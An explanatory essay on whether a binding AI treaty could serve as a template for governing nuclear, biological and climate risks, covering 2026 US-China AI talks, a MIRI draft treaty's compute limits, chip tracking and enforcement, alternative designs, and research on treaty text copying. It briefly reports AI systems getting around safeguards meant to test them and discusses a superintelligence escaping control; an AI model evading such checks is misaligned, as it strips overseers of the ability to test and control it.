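# Could a successful AI treaty serve as a template for governing other global catastrophic risks?

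## The claim, and where AI agreements stand

The claim is that a successful treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could serve as a template for governing other global catastrophic risks, which are risks of harm on a world scale, up to human extinction. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change, and advanced AI has joined them. States have treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the climate, but none that limits the development of dangerous AI. If they concluded one and it worked, diplomats could reuse its clauses and inspection methods for other risks, rely on the institutions it created, or cite it as proof that rivals can agree on such things.

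For this claim, an AI treaty means a binding agreement between states that limits the development of dangerous AI and checks compliance, which excludes declarations and regular dialogues. A template, strictly, is a treaty whose text, structure or methods negotiators reuse in another treaty. People often use the word more loosely to mean a precedent, an earlier case that changes what states think is possible, normal or acceptable, whether or not anyone copies anything from it.

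### What a treaty is, and why these four risks go together

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law. Usually, diplomats negotiate a text and governments sign it, which for most large treaties signals only that they intend to join. Each state then ratifies the treaty under its own constitution (in the United States this takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators present). The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that joined. A state that signs may never ratify. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, and the Senate rejected it in 1999.

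No world police force enforces treaties. A state that breaks one risks retaliation, sanctions and damage to its reputation, and most arms treaties let a party leave on a few months' notice. These weaknesses matter a great deal when a treaty covers a catastrophic danger. A state can stay out and benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself, which economists call free riding, or it can join and cheat. Treaty designers therefore put much of their effort into verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement.

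Writers on global catastrophic risks commonly group AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change together. The European Leadership Network's *How to save the world* (2025) covers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies together because they interact and each could do lasting harm to humanity and the planet. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) similarly argues that governments cannot deal with climate change, weapons of mass destruction and military AI separately. Some of these risks also overlap. The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists engineered pandemics among the dangers of AI itself.

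The historian Michael Bess (2022) gives a fuller reason in *Planet in Peril*. He examines four dangers, which come from fossil fuels, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI. People want these technologies for their great benefits, and each sets off a race in which competitors neglect caution for fear that a rival will get there first. National rules cannot fix that, because a government that holds back alone may lose the race.

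But Bess also describes large differences in how hard the four are to control. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large industrial plants, and they leave a radioactive trace. Bess thinks synthetic biology and AI will be much easier to make and hide, and that far more people will have access to them. So the reasons for grouping the risks are the scale of the harm and the competition behind it. A template has to be about controls, and neither similarity is a reason to expect the same controls to work on all four.

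### Three versions of the claim

The most literal version of the claim is that later treaties could copy parts of an AI treaty. An AI treaty would contain definitions, thresholds, inspection rules and procedures for handling a suspected breach, and the drafters of a biosecurity agreement could reuse some of them. This version is the easiest to test, since anyone can compare the two texts and see what the later one took from the earlier. It also depends least on the AI treaty's success. Drafters can borrow a well-written clause from a treaty that half its parties ignore, though that record would be a reason for caution.

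Another version of the claim is that later talks on pandemics or warheads could use what the treaty leaves behind, without copying its text. This would include an inspectorate with trained staff, a working channel between Washington and Beijing, and officials on both sides who have learned what the other will and won't accept. Success matters more in this version, because a treaty that ended in accusations of cheating would leave mistrust.

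The loosest version of the claim treats an AI treaty as evidence that deep cooperation is possible. If the two leading powers accepted real limits on a technology that both regard as decisive, it would be harder to dismiss such cooperation on climate or nuclear arms as naive. Strictly speaking, that would make the treaty a precedent rather than a template, but it is often what people have in mind.

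One version of the claim can be true while another is false. Suppose an AI treaty worked by counting advanced chips, which are a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that a dangerous activity needs and through which inspectors can monitor or stop it. The treaty might give a climate negotiator no usable text but still change their sense of what China and the United States can agree on.

### Who makes the argument

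Of the writers who treat the four dangers together, Bess comes closest to saying that success in one field helps in another. He writes that each time people work through a planet-level problem, "the boundaries of the possible shift slightly." He compares small reforms to compound interest, citing Western Europe as an example. In 1950 its countries had just come out of a series of devastating wars, and four decades later they signed the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union. He imagines reforms accumulating in the same way worldwide, ending in a mature system of global government around 2150, a date he calls speculative.

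This is the demonstration version, with some of the institutional one mixed in. It involves little copying, because Bess proposes different near-term measures for each field: pacts among selected groups of countries to cut carbon, treaties against destabilizing weapons, better pandemic preparedness, government oversight of synthetic biology, and the promotion of safety research for AI. His outline also doesn't have AI leading the other fields. In 2022 he wrote that AI did not yet pose an existential danger and that the hard problem of controlling it was three to five decades away. The idea that states might cooperate on AI first and then on the older dangers comes from the alarm of the past year or two.

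He also lists the climate treaties, arms control deals and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as steps in the right direction that fell far short, and he blames the habit of every nation fending for itself. If that is the obstacle, the problem has not been a shortage of good models for treaties, which is awkward for the claim.

The technology writer Jamie Metzl, in *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, starts from the same premise but reaches a gloomier conclusion. He argues that pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons and AI share a root cause in the world's failure to solve its collective action problem (groups struggle to do what would benefit them all when each member gains by holding back). So "achieving a miracle in any one issue area" would not be enough, and states that never dealt with the root cause would keep moving from one crisis to the next.

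Whether a shared root cause supports the claim depends on how the AI treaty succeeded. If states found a general way to stop free riding, other fields could use it. If they succeeded only because AI has a convenient chokepoint, Metzl would be right, because the root cause would remain.

Campaigners have begun to link AI and nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) describes AI as an arena of strategic competition, "like nuclear weapons before it", and calls for disarming both races. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes the view that bringing together experts on the two issues had clarified the risk. These are arguments for working on both issues at once, which is compatible with the template claim but different from it.

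### The argument as premises

The premises below are a reconstruction of what the claim requires, because neither Bess nor Metzl sets out the argument step by step.

1. States conclude an AI treaty that includes the United States and China, and it visibly works.
2. Some useful parts of that treaty do not depend on features peculiar to AI, such as a supply of advanced chips that only a few companies can make.
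3. Biological, nuclear and climate risks have the features on which those parts do depend.
4. Negotiators reuse earlier treaties, and a reused design keeps working when it moves to a problem with matching features.
5. One agreement makes the next more likely, through institutions, trust or example, by more than it uses up in political attention and goodwill.
6. The AI treaty would add something that the existing treaties on the other three risks lack.

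It follows that the AI treaty would make effective agreements on the other risks more likely, or better.

Premise 1 is a supposition, not a forecast. The copying version depends on premises 2 to 4, which are about design. The demonstration version doesn't need those and depends almost entirely on premise 5.

Every version needs premise 6, which is easy to overlook. Deep cooperation has happened before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missile sites during the Cold War. Anyone who expects an AI treaty to change minds has to say what it would show that those cases did not. The best answer is probably that it would show today's rivals restraining a technology while private companies were still racing to build it, and before a disaster forced them to. That would be new, but it is unclear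 how much it would sway a government that is holding out on carbon.

### AI diplomacy up to December 2026

States are far from meeting premise 1. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, but it does not limit what anyone may build. Diplomacy in 2026 has mostly produced agreements to continue talks.

The two leading AI powers, the US and China, began their 2026 talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed there to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. In Washington in September, the leaders named it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred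 name for AI) and added a bilateral communication channel. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the dialogue will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and the channel will handle incidents. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

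Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The meeting yielded less. China's account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what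 the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The most specific result concerns military operations. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major one without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The principle is worth having, but it is weak as arms control because an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether a person or a program had made a given decision, and Bessent described no way of checking.

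Meanwhile, both governments kept competing. New US restrictions on Chinese firms' use of advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on the same day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. It is hard to find a settled policy in these statements. In September he had been blunter, telling reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

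The president would struggle to deliver a treaty even if he wanted one. Ratification would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and his party lost both chambers of Congress in November. An analyst quoted by CNA thinks the loss has made it harder for him to carry out what he promises. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a means of competing, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

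Governments outside this pair have asked for more. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal about the most capable AI systems, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of Finland, 2026), which appeared on September 21. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards meant to test them. According to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators access, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when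 AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

This last proposal is the closest any group of leaders came to proposing an AI treaty in 2026, and it is still only a request to explore the idea. Hindustan Times adds that the appeal binds nobody and specifies no thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. At the UN the following day, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). On November 9, in Paris, a group of governments, researchers and AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

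The next occasion is the summit of the G20, the group of large economies, which the United States is hosting in Miami on December 14 and 15 (*ΗΠΑ*, a Reuters report carried by the Greek site myportal.gr). A new institution is unlikely to result. Stan reported in September that Washington would press the other members not to create any AI oversight bodies (*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). In 2025, the red-lines campaigners asked for an international agreement on forbidden uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks before that deadline, there is no sign of one.

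None of these steps limits what anyone may develop, and none includes a means of verification. They do show that ideas are currently moving from other fields to AI. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and it shows how a borrowed design can go wrong. An opinion article, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), argues that the old hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas there is no shared definition of an AI incident.

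If a real AI treaty grows out of these beginnings, many of its mechanisms will probably be adapted from nuclear treaties. It would then help nuclear negotiators as a template only to the extent that the changes made for AI were also useful to them.

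## What an AI treaty would contain, and what each part depends on

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. It has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and its drafters list what they borrowed article by article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with present methods. Their treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving existing AI services running.

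The drafters write that precedent shows "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Their reasons for expecting a given part to work are often specific to AI, so anyone who wants to reuse the treaty for another risk has to know those reasons.

### A ceiling on training

Training an AI model means running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust the model's internal settings. These calculations are usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing. Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the treaty, many of which anyone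 can already download.

The ceiling is low enough that the drafters counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art when they wrote, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The proposals largely agree on using a compute threshold, but they differ by up to a factor of 10,000 on where to set it.

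Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They use compute as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a similar numerical limit, capping American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But yield measures a bomb's destructive power fairly directly, whereas the link between compute and danger is an observed pattern that better algorithms can break.

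### Finding the chips

States cannot enforce a limit on calculations unless they know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and place them in declared facilities open to inspectors. It must then update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

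The monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is based on how long a training run would take. At realistic speeds, that many chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, the limit above which runs are banned. The owner of a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could do small experiments, but a banned run would be impractical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in under three hours.

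The most dangerous sites are also the most visible. A large data centre draws as much power as a town and gives off heat that satellites can detect, and its owner often publicises it. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their practical timetable allows two years to register the smallest covered clusters, but the treaty text says 120 days.

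New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. In 2025, Nvidia designed most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC made around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, guessed that about three factories produced the main component of AI chips, few enough that inspectors could track everything that left them.

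This is the draft's strongest chokepoint, but China was already getting around it. The country had begun building its own supply chain, and the drafters estimate that smugglers had brought in between 100,000 and a million H100 chips.

### Watching what the chips do

Because the draft lets people keep using AI chips, inspectors have to distinguish running an existing model (inference) from training a new one. In a large training run, groups of chips work on separate batches of data and must keep exchanging their results, which takes very fast connections. Inference needs far less traffic between groups. Inspectors could therefore cap the speed of connections between groups, which would leave the chips able to serve users but very inefficient at training together. Inspectors could also ask the owner to declare what the chips had been doing, then rerun a sample of that work elsewhere and compare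 the results.

The draft adds cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors. If no method gives enough assurance, the chips are turned off. Scher describes the research behind these methods as early-stage, and notes that the cap on connections might fail if developers get better at training across scattered sites. Chips that could securely report on their own use might take another two to five years to develop.

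Another assumption may matter more. The drafters judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer, so a treaty could concentrate on training. Models have advanced a lot since then. If some of them can now speed up AI research substantially, inspectors would also have to check what people ask them to do, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder and more invasive.

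### The ban on research

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, make training cheaper, improve AI chips or help developers evade monitoring. The Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which must stop. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. The banned level (10²⁴) is 100 times the level that needs no permission (10²²), and at that rate the gap closes in a little over four years. A developer could then build a model that is forbidden today in about a week on 16 chips, without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate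 they cite, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

The cited precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some nuclear information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

All this depends on there being few relevant experts. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers might be able to develop a quite different approach. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points. That seems right, and the weakness is serious because the limits on compute become less effective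 over time without the ban.

### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council holds power, and its first members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Technical Body's director-general can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Other states can join the treaty, and they can join the Council if its members agree.

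The drafters estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The United States and China can therefore start the treaty but cannot sustain it alone. To attract other countries, the draft lets only members own large clusters or buy advanced AI chips, which gives countries a reason to join because members would control the supply.

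*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an alternative from the same circle. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It sets the same training limits but would be governed very differently. All members meet in a conference with one vote each. A 15-seat council takes most decisions by majority, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states.

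The choice affects inspections. Under both drafts, a member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site. The majority-vote council could order one in China over China's objection. In the version by Scher and colleagues, a request needs consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of themselves. Each could still monitor the other through its own intelligence service, and each would promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar methods. The wording of that promise comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

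A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then order extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that are being used to develop superintelligence, including in countries that never joined, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The drafters cite the Stuxnet computer attack and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. Similar agreements often leave such a right implicit, but the drafters spell it out because they consider deterrence essential and think it works better when states know what to expect. Spelling it out also lets them add limits that may help prevent abuse. A nuclear-armed state seems very unlikely to agree in advance that a rival may bomb its data centres.

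Such enforcement might rarely be necessary, because the harm would also fall on the violator. Scher argues that a nuclear arsenal gives a state an advantage over its opponents, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would kill its makers along with everyone else. If every government believed this, none would want to build an AI that could escape control. They would still be tempted to come close, because each advance short of that point brings money and military strength, and nobody knows where that point is. A government that expected to keep control of a superintelligence would also see a large gain in building one, even though the treaty's drafters consider it suicidal.

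### Two less drastic designs

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in their review, would let development continue until a particular model was found too dangerous. It also has a compute threshold, but crossing it triggers scrutiny. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and test models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. If an institute concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse or from loss of control, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses.

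This requires much less of governments at the start but relies much more on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that no one yet knows how to test for dangerous capabilities reliably and comprehensively, and they quote Britain's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that passes a biology exam may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon, and testers may never think to look for the ability that turns out to matter. Trust is also a problem because, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese body's verdict on Chinese models.

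The third design is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes one and sketches nine possible protocols, on subjects that include access to AI, the sharing of its profits, military uses and concentrations of power. States could negotiate and sign each protocol separately.

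They would begin with a protocol on public safety, which sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk:

- Systems with negligible global risk need no common rules.
- Those with manageable risk need a licence that meets international standards.
- A third tier, which they call tolerable, covers systems that only a joint international laboratory may build and run.
- Nobody may build systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards exist.

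A political council would set the boundaries between tiers, a scientific commission would estimate the risks, an agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, with universal membership as the eventual goal.

The framework relies on almost nothing specific to AI, so it could easily be reused for other risks, but it restrains nobody until states agree on a protocol. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. The tiers depend on more than the framework does, because they need an accepted way of estimating how likely a given system is to cause a catastrophe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention the standard for nuclear plants, where the chance of severe core damage typically has to stay below one in 10,000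 a year. Engineers can estimate that figure from decades of experience with reactors, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the methods for AI are at a very early stage.

### Which parts could travel

The table sorts the main parts of the three designs by what they depend on. AI-specific parts depend on a feature of AI technology or the AI industry. Adaptable parts could work for another risk if that risk had a similar feature. General parts depend mostly on how governments and people behave. None of the drafters divides the parts this way, and some placements are debatable.

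| Kind | Part | Design | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | Ban on training above a compute threshold | Scher draft | Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models |
| AI-specific | Tracking of new chips from the factory | Scher draft | A handful of companies can make advanced AI chips |
| AI-specific | Checks on how chips are used | Scher draft | Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does |
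| Adaptable | Moving dangerous equipment into declared sites | Scher draft | Large data centres are hard to hide |
| Adaptable | Restrictions on research | Scher draft | Few people have the critical skills |
| Adaptable | A two-member council, with other states joining later | Scher draft | Two states are well ahead of the rest |
| Adaptable | Supplies reserved for members | Scher draft | Members control something that outsiders want |
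| Adaptable | Force as a last resort | Scher draft | One violator endangers everyone, and its facilities are visible targets |
| Adaptable | A pause when testers find the risk unacceptable | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Tests can reveal the danger in time, and developers can stop |
| Adaptable | Risk tiers and a joint laboratory | Framework Convention | Experts can estimate the risk, and states can confine the work to one place |
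| General | Broad aims first, protocols later | Framework Convention | States can agree on aims before they agree on limits |
| General | Short-notice inspections | Scher draft | Governments are willing to admit inspectors |
| General | Protection and asylum for whistleblowers | Scher draft | Insiders know about violations and object to them |
| General | Fast technical changes, subject to a veto | Scher draft | States are willing to delegate details to experts |

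The parts that do most to stop dangerous AI are mostly in the AI-specific rows. The general parts are easier to reuse, but many of them came from older treaties. For example, the drafters took challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a nuclear negotiator would have little need for an AI treaty to learn about them.

A few clauses go beyond the treaties they are modeled on. The draft protects whistleblowers and their families and obliges members to offer them asylum, because Scher and colleagues found nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system that would shield an informant from their own government. It also requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, for which they found no ready precedent. If the text of an AI treaty has lessons for other fields, clauses like these are the most likely source, but only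 after states have used them and found that they work.

### Political will, and a treaty that lasts only a few years

None of the three groups thinks that governments are ready. Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. Diplomacy in 2026 has produced no limits either. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite polarised domestic politics and rivalry between states, and think their plan needs arguably unprecedented cooperation. MIRI responds in its May 2026 *Summary* that political will often seems absent until it suddenly appears, perhaps after a near miss or a surge of public concern. This is true of some policies, but that is no basis for predicting whether it will be true of AI.

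If a crisis did produce a treaty, it might not last. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to stay until researchers have shown over several years that they can make advanced AI safe, but they accept that keeping them that long may be impractical. For instance, a secret project might succeed, or leaders might fear one so much that they abandon the treaty and race to build superintelligence themselves.

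Falling compute requirements for training would weaken the treaty even if everyone behaved well. If the research ban failed and the compute needed kept falling threefold each year, inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of the clusters they monitor at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so by the fourth or fifth year inspectors would be looking for home computers. The drafters doubt anyone could monitor these and think it would be wrong to try.

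A treaty that held for five years could still be worth having. The drafters think a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. Its value as a template would depend on why it ended. If it ended because training became too cheap to control, it would still be a usable model for governing dangers whose key ingredient stays scarce, and a warning for any field where the dangerous methods get cheaper every year. Its clauses on whistleblowers or rapid technical changes might have worked well throughout.

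The institutions would have had little time to mature. If registering the smallest clusters takes two years, inspectors would have full coverage for only three years of a five-year treaty. Diplomats who began work on a pandemic or warhead agreement because the AI treaty was succeeding could also easily find that it had collapsed before they finished. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent talks.

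## How treaty texts are copied

The most literal kind of transfer is reusing sentences from an old treaty. In 2008 Canada signed a trade agreement with Peru whose annexes on government purchasing included a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia around the same time, and someone had apparently pasted in text from the wrong agreement. Allee and Elsig (2015) start from this mistake in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* and ask how common such copying is.

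### How much text trade agreements share

Allee and Elsig studied preferential trade agreements, in which governments lower trade barriers for each other but not for everyone else. Their 2015 draft covers 211 English-language agreements from 1954 to 2009, each between two parties (a party can be a bloc such as the European Union). They removed most of the annexes and the opening and closing sentences, which contain names and dates. They then used software to compare each agreement with those that already existed, a total of 22,351 pairs, and counted text as shared wherever at least five words in a row matched.

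The median agreement shared 69 percent of its text with a single earlier one. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99 percent the same. These figures count matches as short as five words, and any two legal texts share some stock phrases of that length. But when Allee and Elsig counted only whole matching sentences in a sample of pairs, the overlap fell by just ten percent on average.

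A later published version covers several hundred agreements. The best-known figure comes from its abstract, which appears in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. At least one hundred agreements took 80 percent or more of their content from one earlier treaty. The overlap was even higher in important chapters, so the copying is not confined to ceremonial passages.

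Copying was most common among governments with few trained negotiators, which relied on existing texts, and among powerful governments, which used it to spread the rules they preferred. Central and eastern European countries dominate the draft's list of the heaviest copiers, mostly with agreements from the 1990s, when they were rebuilding their economies and signing many agreements within a few years. In nearly all the most extreme cases, a government was reusing one of its own treaties.

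These figures describe each agreement's closest match, but most pairs of trade agreements have little wording in common. Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal, in *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, compared 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009 and found that only about 2 percent of pairs were similar enough to count as sharing boilerplate (standard wording that drafters reuse). Agreements with similar wording form groups, usually centred on one government or region.

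### How wording gets from one treaty to the next

To find out what links the members of a family, Peacock and her colleagues focused on clauses about labour rights, found in 135 of the agreements, and the environment, found in 107. They broke each clause into overlapping five-word sequences, counted how often each sequence occurred, and scored every pair of clauses from 0 (no sequences in common) to 1 (the same sequences in the same proportions). Two labour clauses from American agreements, one with Jordan and one with Central America, differ in only a few words and score 0.65. The researchers counted any score of 0.5 or more as shared boilerplate.

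The odds that two agreements shared boilerplate were about 80 percent lower for labour clauses and 88 percent lower for environmental ones if the agreements had no party in common than if they did. The estimates imply that each extra year between two agreements cut the odds by about a fifth for labour clauses and an eighth for environmental ones. Clauses that many agreements already contained were also more likely to be copied again.

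*Templates for Trade* (Arbia, 2013) distinguishes vertical use of a template, in which one government reuses it in its own treaties over the years, from horizontal use, in which it spreads among the countries of a region. American agreements showed clear vertical use, though the template kept changing. Environmental provisions grew in small steps. Corruption provisions were vague until 2006, when negotiators adopted precise legal definitions that they then left mostly unchanged. EU negotiators instead rewrote their environmental provisions for each partner, or at most for each region.

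Horizontal use was harder to find. The members of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) seem to have followed the EU's agreements to some extent, but Arbia found no clear sign that Mexico and Chile had adopted American provisions. Some of this evidence is crude because it comes from counting how often certain topics appear.

Global bodies are another source of treaty text. Arbia describes the World Trade Organization as an institution that limits what trade agreements may contain and also offers models for them, for instance on settling disputes. Alschner and Elsig (2022) write that international institutions in many fields of law have gone further and drafted model texts for states to use as blueprints.

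An AI treaty could influence later treaties through shared members, since the United States and China would be parties both to it and to almost any serious agreement on pandemics, warheads or carbon. In trade, however, the same ministry usually negotiates a country's successive treaties on the same subject, whereas the officials who negotiate on warheads may never have read the AI treaty. An AI agency is less likely to influence later treaties by publishing model texts, because it would have no obvious mandate to draft rules for laboratories or missile sites.

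### Why negotiators copy

Copying text from earlier treaties saves lawyers from drafting and checking every sentence, and the two sides are less likely to quarrel over small details if the wording is already familiar. A government that uses the same clause in all its agreements can also carry them out in the same way, and knows that the clause fits its own laws.

Officials have also seen how others interpret old wording and roughly what it commits them to. But this record can be misleading if nobody has yet made serious use of the clause. Allee and Elsig give the example of investment treaties, in which supposedly routine clauses on disputes between investors and governments turned out to have major effects on the signatory states.

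Powerful states also copy treaty texts to spread rules that suit them. Allee and Lugg (2016) compared the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement among countries around the Pacific, with its members' earlier agreements. The ten it most resembled were all American, and its most controversial chapters drew heavily on American texts.

Researchers disagree about how much this last motive explains. Peacock and colleagues found that rich countries' agreements were no more likely than others to share labour or environmental boilerplate, and concluded that negotiators copy mainly for efficiency. But they point out that these clauses are mostly soft promises, and a powerful state has little reason to fight over the wording of a promise that nobody will enforce. Allee and Elsig acknowledge in their draft that a large country's text could keep reappearing because of either pressure or convenience.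 Power probably matters more where a clause places real burdens on states, as the central clauses of an AI treaty would.

Later treaties that copied an AI treaty's text could inherit the advantages that its strongest parties had secured. If an AI treaty gave Washington and Beijing a veto over inspections, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does, they might well want the same rule in a biosecurity agreement and could defend it as standard language.

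### What trade agreements cannot show

Trade negotiators repeatedly face much the same problem. Albania wanted from Moldova roughly what it wanted from Bosnia and Herzegovina, so a text that suited one agreement was likely to suit the other. The same is true of investment treaties, of which there are more than 3,000. *Last Year's Model?* (Haftel, Link and Broude, 2022) notes that many states have written model agreements because they negotiate similar ones so often. Even then, the final treaties commonly depart from the model.

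States sign many trade agreements, but they have one main convention on biological weapons and would probably conclude one main treaty on AI. Reusing the AI text would therefore mean applying it to a different problem, and the trade studies contain almost no cases of that. Even the labour and environmental clauses were copied from one trade agreement to another.

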